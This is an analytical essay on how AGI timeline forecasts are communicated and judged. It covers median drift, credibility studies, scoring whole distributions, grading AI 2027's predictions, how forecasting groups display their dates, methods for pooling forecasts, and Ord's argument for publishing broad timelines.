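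For the first five years, this forecaster would keep saying that AGI is four or five years away. This follows from having a wide distribution, because each year without AGI makes the slower possibilities more likely, though it can sound like making excuses. If AGI hasn't arrived by June 2033, a critic could count the first four medians in the table as four failed predictions, but all four missed because of that one outcome, which the forecaster initially gave a 35% chance.

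The uncertainty can also grow. The 80% interval is nearly 17 years wide at the start of 2026, but in January 2031 it would run from September 2031 to late 2051, about 20 years. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should make the group less uncertain about when AI will automate coding. A team member replied that it should on average, but that they might become less confident if the date started to look later, because the uncertainty would be spread over more years in the right tail.

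This drift is consistent with the rule that a forecaster who expects to lower a probability later should lower it now. The example forecaster gives a 50% probability to AGI by the end of 2030 and will lower it to 47% if 2026 ends without AGI. But there is also a 5.4% chance that AGI arrives during 2026, which would raise the probability to 100%. The weighted average of the two, 0.054 × 100% + 0.946 × 47%, is 50%, so the forecaster expects no change overall. Until AGI arrives, people reading the forecasts see only the decline.

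Readers can separate drift from a real change of mind by comparing how far the median moved with how far waiting alone would have moved it. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when AI 2027 came out. If his distribution was about as wide as the example's, nine months without AGI would have moved his median later by about four months. By January 2026 he had moved it later by about two and a half years, so nearly all of the shift came from a change of mind.

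Time passing without AGI can never by itself move a median earlier, so Kokotajlo and Lifland must have had new evidence or changed their judgement when they moved their dates earlier in April 2026.

### Shane Legg's 2025

At least one well-known AGI date has already passed. At the end of 2009 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote that he had spent ten years predicting "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". In the same post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he gave a fuller forecast, with a most likely year of about 2025, a mean of 2028, and a 90% chance that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

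Legg added that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did, but he doesn't seem to think it has happened yet either. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he sees a 50 percent chance that by 2028 an AI agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

The flat prediction therefore failed, but the fuller forecast did not. Legg later described his distribution as lognormal, and a lognormal curve with his mode and mean puts about 40% of the probability before the end of 2025, which leaves about a 60% chance that AGI would not arrive by then. The width of the distribution may deserve criticism, but that criticism could already be made in 2009. Carl Shulman commented under the post that a 90% chance for such a narrow window needed a good explanation of why other experts disagreed.

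In 2011, Legg gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. TIME reports the 50% figure and says that, by Legg's account, he first made that prediction more than two decades ago. If he had since learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his median should have moved to the mid-2030s. It is still 2028, so presumably he thinks recent progress has offset the delay, unless "minimal AGI" is an easier milestone than the one he had in mind in 2011.

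AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an anonymous online tally, lists Legg's 2011 forecast as incorrect because 2018 passed without human-level AI, even though Legg had given that outcome a 90% chance. The tally describes his forecast as a distribution rather than a date, but its verdict is based on the earliest part of that distribution.

### How people judge a miss

Many people treat any year named in a forecast as a deadline. In the Forethought essay, Ord writes that academics may hope people will hear the year as a median, but most hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He worries that when such a year passes uneventfully, people will write off the forecaster and perhaps everyone associated with them. He expects some of this reaction to AI 2027.

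A closely related mistake is to call a forecast wrong because it landed on what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the "wrong side of maybe". If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, people say the forecaster was wrong, although it should stay dry on three in ten such days. A distribution of AGI dates will always end up on the wrong side of maybe if AGI is late enough, because once the median has passed, a critic can choose a date by which the forecaster thought AGI more likely than not. For instance, if AGI hasn't arrived by January 2032, a critic can point out that the example forecaster gave it a 57% chance of arriving by then.

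A forecaster can lose trust even over a date that was not their median when they published it. When the AI Futures Project released its December 2025 model, one reader commented that moving from 2027 to 2031 seemed "such a drastic slowdown" that they had lost some trust in the group.

*When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) describes three experiments on whether the wording of a forecast changes how much credibility an expert loses when an event they called improbable happens. In the first, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of how far a lava flow would reach. Some read that it was "unlikely" to extend 3.5 km, some read "20% likelihood", and some read both, in either order. After learning that the lava had flowed beyond 3.5 km, they rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness again.

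The expert lost credibility in every version, least with the number alone and most with the word alone. The expert lost significantly more credibility with "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone.

In the second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts of floods and forest fires, "10–30% likelihood" protected the expert's credibility as well as "20%" did. In the third, with 246 people, the width of the range made no significant difference. Jenkins and colleagues suspect that "unlikely" made the event more surprising when it happened. The word also drew attention away from the event in the climate experiments. The wording had no clear effect on what people said they would do, such as evacuating a city.

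Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested the same idea with a financial adviser's forecast that a stock would rise. The adviser called a rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a matching percentage. Unlike the earlier researchers, they also included cases where the more probable outcome occurred. The results were the same in both of their experiments, with 258 and 601 people:

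| Forecast | Outcome | Adviser had more credibility with |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance | It happened | A number |
| Low chance | It did not happen | A word |
| High chance | It happened | No difference |
| High chance | It did not happen | No difference |

A missed AGI date is most like the case in the bottom row of the table. A forecaster who wrote "75% by 2035" will probably lose as much credibility at the end of 2035 as one who wrote "likely by 2035". Numbers would help more if AGI came early, because a forecaster who wrote "a 20% chance by 2028" should be judged less harshly than one who wrote "unlikely by 2028". Neither team tested a 50% chance, so we don't know how people would judge a median. Fan charts reduced the effect of the worst misses in inflation forecasts, which is a little more encouraging, but that finding was about how far people moved away from the forecast, not what they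 thought of the forecaster.

People in these experiments rated advisers' credibility about three points lower on ten-point scales when the outcome the adviser had called more likely didn't happen than when it did. But if an adviser is calibrated, stocks they give a 70% chance of rising should fail to rise three times in ten.

Collins and Mandel also found that people were mostly judging advice. The gap between a forecast's probability and the outcome was related to credibility, but not after controlling for how clearly people thought the adviser had recommended buying or not buying, and whether that turned out well. Collins and Mandel suggest giving the probability as a number and making any recommendation separately, with reasons. This would suit AGI forecasters, who could give even odds of AGI by the end of 2030 and separately advise governments to have a plan before 2028. That advice can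 be sound even if AGI takes until 2045.

### Scoring the whole distribution

A fairer test would use every date in the forecast instead of one. The Brier score for each year is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave to AGI by the end of that year and the outcome, which is 1 if AGI has arrived and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better. Adding up the yearly scores gives a ranked probability score, which rewards forecasters for putting their probability close to the true date.

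The table shows total scores through 2045 for three forecasts made at the start of 2026. The third forecast assigns a 100% probability to AGI arriving in 2030.

| AGI arrives in | Median wait of 5 years | Median wait of 20 years | "AGI in 2030" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 2030 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 2033 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Not by the end of 2045 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 16.0 |

If AGI arrives in 2033, more than two years after the first forecaster's median, that forecaster still beats the rival easily. The rival's flat prediction wins only if it is right or almost right. In the last row, where the wait is long, the flat prediction does much worse than the first forecaster's, although critics would accuse both forecasters of having said "about 2030".

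Nobody can compute the full score until AGI arrives or 2045 ends. Until then, a running total is misleading, because whoever gave the later dates always leads. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the rival would be ahead by 0.01 to 0.55, but AGI in 2033 would then reverse the order. Even the full score could be luck, because it comes from a single event.

Scoring an AGI forecast also requires a definition of AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out that the report doesn't define AGI, in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone can score that prediction. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, which few forecasters do. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. To grade the AGI prediction, he will first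 have to decide what he meant by AGI.

### Grading the predictions that come first

Forecasters can test their AGI forecasts before AGI arrives if they also predict what should happen along the way. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's new model asked for small, specific predictions that people could check before 2031.

AI 2027 contains many such predictions, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked the ones for 2025. For each quantity, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, so that 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. They put the overall pace at roughly 65%. The individual results varied a great deal:

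- **Fixing software bugs:** the scenario had AI rising from 72% to 85% on the SWE-bench Verified test by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's leading company.
- **Coding time horizon:** progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve they had actually published, which contained an error.

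Dividing the scenario's waiting times by the pace converts that pace into dates. An event two years into the scenario would take about three years at 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At the slower pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

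The 65% is a rough figure. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the individual predictions instead of grouping them by category first, a method they considered worse, they got 75%. They also graded their own predictions, using their own estimates of things nobody can measure directly, such as how much AI speeds up research inside companies.

By July they thought reality was moving at about 75% of the story's pace, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. Reality may have sped up relative to the story, but the two gradings aren't directly comparable, because they had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which AI progress had been so slow. The largest error in the August grading was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The story was also wrong to have China's government merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

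Kokotajlo uses the gradings to adjust his own forecast. He writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are following it, and shifts the remaining dates according to the pace. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This moved his August forecast by only a month, since his other methods gave similar dates. This is a good use for a scenario because readers can see that it is running late without concluding that it was worthless.

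In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared the predictions of a wider group of forecasters with 18 months of progress and found that most had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

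Todd, too, mostly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. That result favours a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance over Todd by about 7 to 1, far more than a missed median can favour any sceptic. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for such a result was about 2054.

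Forecasts that are too early attract more ridicule than forecasts that are too late. People can criticize a forecast of "AGI by 2027" once that date passes, but they can't tell that a forecast of 2054 was too late until AGI arrives, and by then they are talking about AGI instead of the forecast. A fair record would count both kinds of error.

Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, but it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. He chose which forecasts to compare, and they mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. AI can improve quickly on those while other things AGI needs lag behind. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far.

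Results for 2025 alone were more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the survey's respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, above the actual 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

As of early December 2026, it's too early to call AI 2027 a miss, because the year in its title hasn't begun. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it doesn't, then by Bayes' rule the evidence would favor someone who had ruled it out over them by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.9. If no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, that would count against all of them, since they all thought it likely to arrive that year. But their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately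 slows AI development. If companies or governments slow it substantially in 2027, the outcome won't show whether the forecasters were right.

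## How AI forecasting groups present their timelines

People can score a whole distribution only if the forecaster publishes it. The best-known forecasting groups mostly do, but their pages differ in what they show first, and people usually quote the number they can see without clicking.

### What visitors see first

The AI Futures Project's home page shows its team's probability curves for when AI will fully automate software engineering. A bracket beside the curves shows when events would happen under each of the five plans in AI 2040, but a hurried visitor could mistake it for a range of likely dates.

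In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used the group's interactive model, hosted on a separate site, to draw one density curve per forecaster, labelled with the forecaster's name and 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates. Visitors can overlay several forecasters' curves, change the inputs, and switch between three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. One method uses AI's effect on coding speed, another uses AI companies' revenue, and the third uses METR's task lengths. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results.

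This display gives more information than the others, but it takes some learning. Each forecaster has a curve from the model and another for their all-things-considered view, which depends only partly on the model's inputs. For example, the model ignores AI's effect on chip design and production, an effect that should shorten the wait between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Lifland and colleagues explain that Halstead therefore randomly capped this wait in each simulated future at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped. In a quarter of the futures he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for unknown obstacles. Someone who changes the model's inputs gets a new model curve but can't tell how Halstead would adjust it.

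The group's written updates also contain many dates. For the November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues made simple extrapolations and also ran the full model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in those futures was February 2027, months earlier than most of the extrapolations, but the headline gave only "2027".

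Metaculus gives a single date first, then a range in brackets. Some time after mid-May 2026, its list of questions gave the arrival of the first general AI system as "08 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 - Oct 2036)", based on about 1,900 forecasters. The list doesn't explain the range. Visitors who opened an earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), found a cumulative distribution and learned that the bracketed dates were the 25% and 75% points. The community therefore saw a 50% chance that the true date would fall outside the range. Readers used to 90% or 95% intervals will greatly overestimate the chance that it falls inside, and giving the median to the day makes the forecast look even more precise.

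In that earlier version, when about 1,500 people had made forecasts, the median was April 2030 and the brackets ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By 2026 the median had moved seven months later, but the 75% date had moved a year and a half earlier. A journalist who compared only the medians would have reported a delay and missed that the community now considered a very long wait less likely.

A prediction market has copied Metaculus's question under the same title, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, but it displays the mean, which it calls the "expected" date. That date is early 2036, more than five years after Metaculus's median. The market's traders may disagree with Metaculus's users, but a right-skewed distribution would put the mean later than the median even if the two groups agreed completely.

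The Forecasting Research Institute presents its expert panel's results as a list of findings. The heading for the AGI finding, which comes from a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". This forecast assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that appears only in the text below the heading. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Under the same condition, the forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

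Multiplying by 80%, as in the first section's example, gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between the last two dates, the overall median is about 2057. This calculation is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. But it suggests that the heading's date of 2050 is about seven years too early for readers who take it as an unconditional median. Lee quoted it as one when comparing three groups' forecasts, although he took care to include the panel's definition of AGI.

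The panel collects much more than a forecast year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The institute also publishes fuller results on some other questions. When it asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to level 10, it reported both the average and each person's most likely level. Between 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' most common choice rose a whole level, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", while their average rose by only 0.39. Reporting both measures for AGI dates would show readers how much more a mode can move than an average.

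AI Impacts surveys thousands of AI researchers every few years. It fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves into one cumulative curve. It has sometimes drawn a sample of the individual curves in grey behind the average. These are the best part of the chart because they show how much researchers disagree, but people who only read about the survey rarely see them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, opens by giving the 2023 survey's result as 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, with no interval for either date.

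Epoch AI's review of timelines collects other people's forecasts and compares them as cumulative probabilities. A cumulative curve has no peak marking the most likely year, so readers won't mistake that year for the prediction, but they can still pick out the year when the curve crosses 50% and ignore the rest. Epoch AI also combined the forecasts, using weights based on how much its staff trusted each one. It warned readers not to take those weights too literally, and to be extra cautious because the forecasts define their milestones differently.

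### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey can fix the probability and ask for a year ("By what year is there a 50% chance of AGI?") or fix the year and ask for a probability ("What is the chance of AGI by 2040?").

AI Impacts asks some researchers how likely an event is by a given year, and asks the rest in what year it will reach a given probability. Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, people gave later forecasts when the question fixed the year. One possible reason is that asking for a year implies the event will happen, while asking for a probability makes it easy to answer "5%".

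Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both versions to ask when AI will be able to feel and perceive the world from its own point of view. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, and each person answered one version. The table gives the median answers:

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
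| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The public's answers conflict. People asked for a year put the 90% point at 2075, but people asked for a probability gave only 60% by 2100. This is probably mainly because the people naming years could not answer "never". In a separate question, at least half of the public gave a chance of 25% or more that AI will never have such experiences. For those people, the chance that it happens by any given year is at most 75%, so they could not name a 90% year that matched their view.

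Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two versions. This is consistent with the table, because they compared people's medians, and the versions conflict mostly at late dates. Either version might therefore work for a group that publishes only medians, but one that publishes a 90% date has to let people answer "never".

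How a survey averages its answers can affect the result more than how it asks the question. The researchers' median answer for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving was 2050, but their mean was 2101 because a minority gave extremely late dates.

### Combining forecasters who disagree

Suppose that, at the start of 2027, one forecaster's median for AGI is mid-2029 and another's is mid-2045. Both distributions are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5, which is narrower than most AGI forecasts and makes the disagreement easier to see. The first forecaster's 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2031 and the second's from 2036 to 2062, so they don't overlap.

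The simplest way to combine the two forecasts is to take the median of their medians, which for two forecasts is the midpoint, mid-2037. That date represents neither forecaster's view, since the early forecaster gives a 0.3% chance that AGI will arrive within a year of it and the late forecaster gives 8%.

With three people, the median of their medians can give no indication of how much one of them disagrees. If a second early forecaster joins, that median becomes mid-2029, and it would still be mid-2029 if the late forecaster's median were 2145.

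The alternative is to average the probabilities for each date. The original two forecasters give AGI an 83% chance and a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, which average to 41%. Repeating this for every date produces a cumulative curve with a median of October 2033 and an 80% interval from August 2028 to March 2055. The curve climbs steeply around 2029, almost levels off in the early 2030s and climbs again in the 2040s, so a reader can see that it combines two different opinions.

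People sometimes combine odds instead. In an update to Epoch AI's review, Atkinson fitted a curve to each forecaster's predictions and then took the geometric mean of their odds. For two people, this means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. In the example, 83% is odds of 4.8 to 1 and 0.1% is odds of about 0.0011 to 1. The square root of their product is 0.072, or a probability of 7%.

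| AGI by the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Average probability | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 83% | 0.1% | 41% | 7% |
| 2033 | 98% | 3% | 50% | 53% |
| 2040 | 99.97% | 29% | 64% | 97% |
| 2050 | Over 99.99% | 70% | 85% | 99.9% |

Both methods give the same median, but combining odds shrinks the 80% interval from more than 26 years to about six (May 2031 to August 2037). It puts 71% of the probability in the gap between the two forecasters' own intervals, where each of them had put just under 10%. This happens because the forecaster who is closer to certainty dominates the combined result in each row. The early forecaster is almost certain that AGI will arrive before 2040, and the late forecaster is almost certain that it won't arrive by 2030.

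For the group that Atkinson analysed, the result was close to the group's own average: 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. Presumably those forecasters' curves overlapped far more than the two in the example. When forecasters disagree sharply, averaging the probabilities is safer.

The AI Futures Project avoids the problem by not combining its members' curves. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement leaves it unclear whether 2039 and 2065 are a typical expert's dates or come from a pooled distribution. If they are a typical expert's, they show that person's uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts.

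A survey question can also confuse disagreement among experts with probability. The panel's 2025 figure of 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 came from a question about what percentage of panelists would pick each scenario as closest to reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to pick "rapid", would answer 23% despite believing that rapid progress has no chance of happening. The institute corrected its report, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

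### Forecasts of different things

Forecasts about different events aren't comparable, however carefully they are displayed or pooled. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between AI having a capability, organisations deploying it and society changing as a result. These could happen many years apart, and the researchers think mixing them up causes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
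|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | A company would rather lose its human coders than its coding AI | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test with hard questions | Median November 2030 |
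| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines fully automate every human occupation | Median 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the AI to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that performed this well but cost ten times as much as human labour might count as TED-AI but not as the panel's AGI. The institute's announcement isn't entirely consistent, since a footnote describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar than beating 90% of professionals.

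Combining Metaculus forecasts that use different definitions of general AI can put superintelligence before general AI. The site's median forecast for "weakly general" AI is September 2027, and its median for the time from then to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding them puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. One explanation is that medians can't simply be added, and that only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Another is that Metaculus's stronger definition of general AI includes a robotics test, which an AI could fail even if it were superhuman at thinking.

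Forecasters would still disagree if they shared clear definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. For example, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters use the same definition of AC and the same model, but their 90% dates span 40 years.

Forecasts are also hard to compare when they assume different conditions. Metaculus asks when general AI will arrive, so its users have to allow for governments slowing AI down, whereas the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody does. A reader who accepts the November range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond then, would have an overall range of 26–49%. AI Impacts sets a milder condition by asking researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption,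 and people almost never mention this when they quote 2047.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters more often ask how timelines would differ under different policies or levels of investment, because a government can't tell from an unconditional 20% chance whether its own decisions would change the figure. These conditional forecasts would be more useful to governments, but they would also create more numbers that people could quote without their conditions.

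Finally, readers need to know when a forecast was made and whether a newer one exists. The AI Futures Project saves its forecasts by date and charts how its members' views have changed since 2021. But the "latest forecasts" link that Kokotajlo and colleagues added to the AI 2027 site still led to the January 2026 forecasts after the group had published AI 2040 in July. The group had already moved its dates earlier once by then. Lee's November 2026 comparison used Kokotajlo's April date for AC, although the group had published a forecast with an earlier date in August.

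### Comparing the formats

| Format | Is the milestone defined? | Are early and late tails visible? | Is the mode told from the median? | Are conditions stated? | Can past versions be found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's model | Yes | Yes, with 10% and 90% dates | Yes, the curve has a peak and a marked median | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, by date |
| Metaculus | Yes, after a click | Partly, since the list stops at 25% and 75% | No, it leads with an unlabelled median | Not needed, since forecasts allow for slowdowns | Yes, in the question's history |
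| Epoch AI's review | Varies by forecast | Yes | Partly, since only the median is easy to read off | Varies by forecast | Partly, in the original reports |
| AI Impacts surveys | Yes | Yes, on the curves | Partly, since only the median is easy to read off | Yes, in the question | Yes, in earlier surveys |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Yes, but a footnote differs | Partly, with 25% and 75% dates | No, it gives only a median | Partly, in the text but not the heading | Yes, in earlier surveys |

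## The case for publishing distributions and the objections to it

Most AI forecasting groups already publish distributions somewhere. People disagree about whether a distribution, or a summary of one, should replace the single date that readers see first. The case for replacing it has four premises:

1. People who forecast AGI are very unsure when it will arrive.
2. A single date hides this from readers.
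3. Readers can take in a distribution, or at least a good summary of one.
4. The gain in accuracy is worth more than the loss of clarity and attention.

If all four hold, forecasters should publish the whole distribution and never give a single date on its own.

### Ord's "Broad Timelines"

Ord made the best-known version of this case in a March 2026 Forethought essay. He thinks most people should spread their probability widely instead of trying to decide whether timelines are short or long.

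One reason to publish distributions is that experts disagree. Well-informed people from several fields, each with evidence the others lack, have reached very different dates. Anyone who gives a narrow range must think it very unlikely that an equally capable peer who disagrees has the better view, although between equals that should happen half the time. The disagreement has also persisted despite a lot of new evidence. Nearly everyone has moved their forecast earlier, and many sceptics now expect AGI in 10 to 20 years, which counted as a "short" timeline before ChatGPT.

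Ord's other reason is that experts' own distributions are wide. Even Kokotajlo, a leading figure among people with short timelines, had an 80% interval of more than two decades in January 2026. Every 80% interval in the forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023 was at least 50 years wide.

Ord suspects that some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people are describing different parts of similar distributions. Ord's own distribution supports both those who worry about AI, who point out that it could transform the world within a few years, and more conservative people, who reply that it will more likely take 10 to 20 years than just a few.

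His split of Kokotajlo's January distribution for TED-AI by American presidential term shows why this matters for planning:

| Arrival of TED-AI | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term (to January 2033) | 35% |
| The term after that (to January 2037) | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

TED-AI has a 28% chance of arriving before the next term, a 35% chance of arriving during it, and a 37% chance of arriving after it. A government that planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely single term, would therefore have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord objects that such a government would have no protection if AI came early and would waste the extra time if it came late.

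Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead in AI, American limits on chip exports may have backfired by pushing China to build its own industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Plans for a late arrival of AGI should therefore depend less on who is in charge today.

The chance of late arrival also makes slow projects worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI coming sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's January distribution for TED-AI, it would have kept about half. Planning around a single date is much cruder, because someone who took "2030" literally would abandon the book and someone who took Ord's median of 2038 literally would ignore the risk.

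One person who replied to the essay agreed with most of it but still thought most people should work on short timelines. They argued that AGI is more dangerous if it arrives early, that a world like today's is easier to plan for, and that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AGI comes late. They gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. So someone can accept a wide distribution without accepting Ord's plan, which is another reason for forecasters to keep their probabilities separate from their advice.

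### How well the premises hold

Most forecasters are very unsure, though not about every milestone. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder was only a little over three years wide. A single date leaves out less information when the interval is that narrow, but readers can't know it is narrow unless they see it.

Ord also argues that forecasters *should* be unsure, but publishing distributions makes sense even if he is wrong about that, because a confident forecaster's narrow curve is informative too. His advice to take other experts' views into account can make published forecasts less useful. If ten people shift their curves towards the same well-known forecaster, anyone who averages the ten will count that forecaster's opinion many times. The person who replied to Ord tries to avoid this by giving figures close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone.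 Forecasters who do defer could say roughly how much it changed their dates.

A single date hides the forecaster's uncertainty. Ord expects almost everyone to hear "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years", but most forecasters mean a much wider range.

A full probability curve would be too hard for many readers, since only half of the British public could work out a probability from a fan chart. A best estimate with an early and a late date is easier to understand, and there is some evidence that people trust it more. Stanford (2019) describes an experiment by Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues in which 1,174 American adults read a prediction of sea-level rise over the next century. Some read only the most likely rise, about four feet. Others also read that it could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage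 points higher in the second group.

That experiment measured trust rather than understanding, and the sea-level range was symmetric, unlike most AGI forecasts. But it needed only two short sentences, one for the estimate and one for the extremes, which is about as much as a newspaper will print.

The last premise, that accuracy is worth the loss of attention, is the hardest to test. *AI 2027* may owe some of its reach to its title, but attention doesn't necessarily lead to action. In Menon and Zhang's job-loss experiment, reported by UC Merced, naming 2026 produced no more support for new policies than naming 2060 did. That is evidence against naming an early year to persuade voters. The experiment didn't test whether an early year gets more people to start reading, since everyone in it had to read the text.

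Giving a range may also protect a forecaster's reputation when a forecast goes wrong. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) found that people looking back on a forecast tended to blame its source less, and find the source more credible, if it had given a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The later volcano and flood experiments found no such advantage. Both sets of experiments used probability ranges like "10–30%", not ranges of dates, so the benefit for AGI forecasters is possible but unproven.

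The case is therefore strong for a forecaster who wants to inform people, but weaker for someone who mainly wants strangers to read a scenario.

### Headlines will still give one year

Journalists will shorten whatever they receive, so publishing more detail isn't enough to prevent misreporting. The AI Futures Project had already put an interactive model online when newspapers misreported its forecast dates in January 2026.

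If people will quote only one line of a forecast, the forecaster should write that line. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's usual short answer in late 2025 was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". That is short enough to quote, but "lots" could mean three years or thirty. "Even odds by 2030, but it could take until 2050" is hardly longer and gives readers some idea of how large the uncertainty is.

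Forecasters also write their own headlines, and few AGI headlines would meet the European Food Safety Authority's standards. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* instructs press officers not to make titles and headlines sound more certain than the scientists are, and to state clearly any condition a conclusion depends on.

A published distribution is useful even if the press misreports it, because anyone can check the article against it. Readers can't do that if the forecaster has only given a year in interviews.

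### Uncertainty as an excuse

Ord has said that the best single summary of when AI will arrive is something like "We don't know". Officials could easily take this as permission to do nothing. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes the same problem in climate policy, where political actors point to uncertainty to delay action or to attack scientists whose findings are inconvenient. It adds that scientists who claim to know more than they do can also lose the public's trust, so hiding the uncertainty is risky too.

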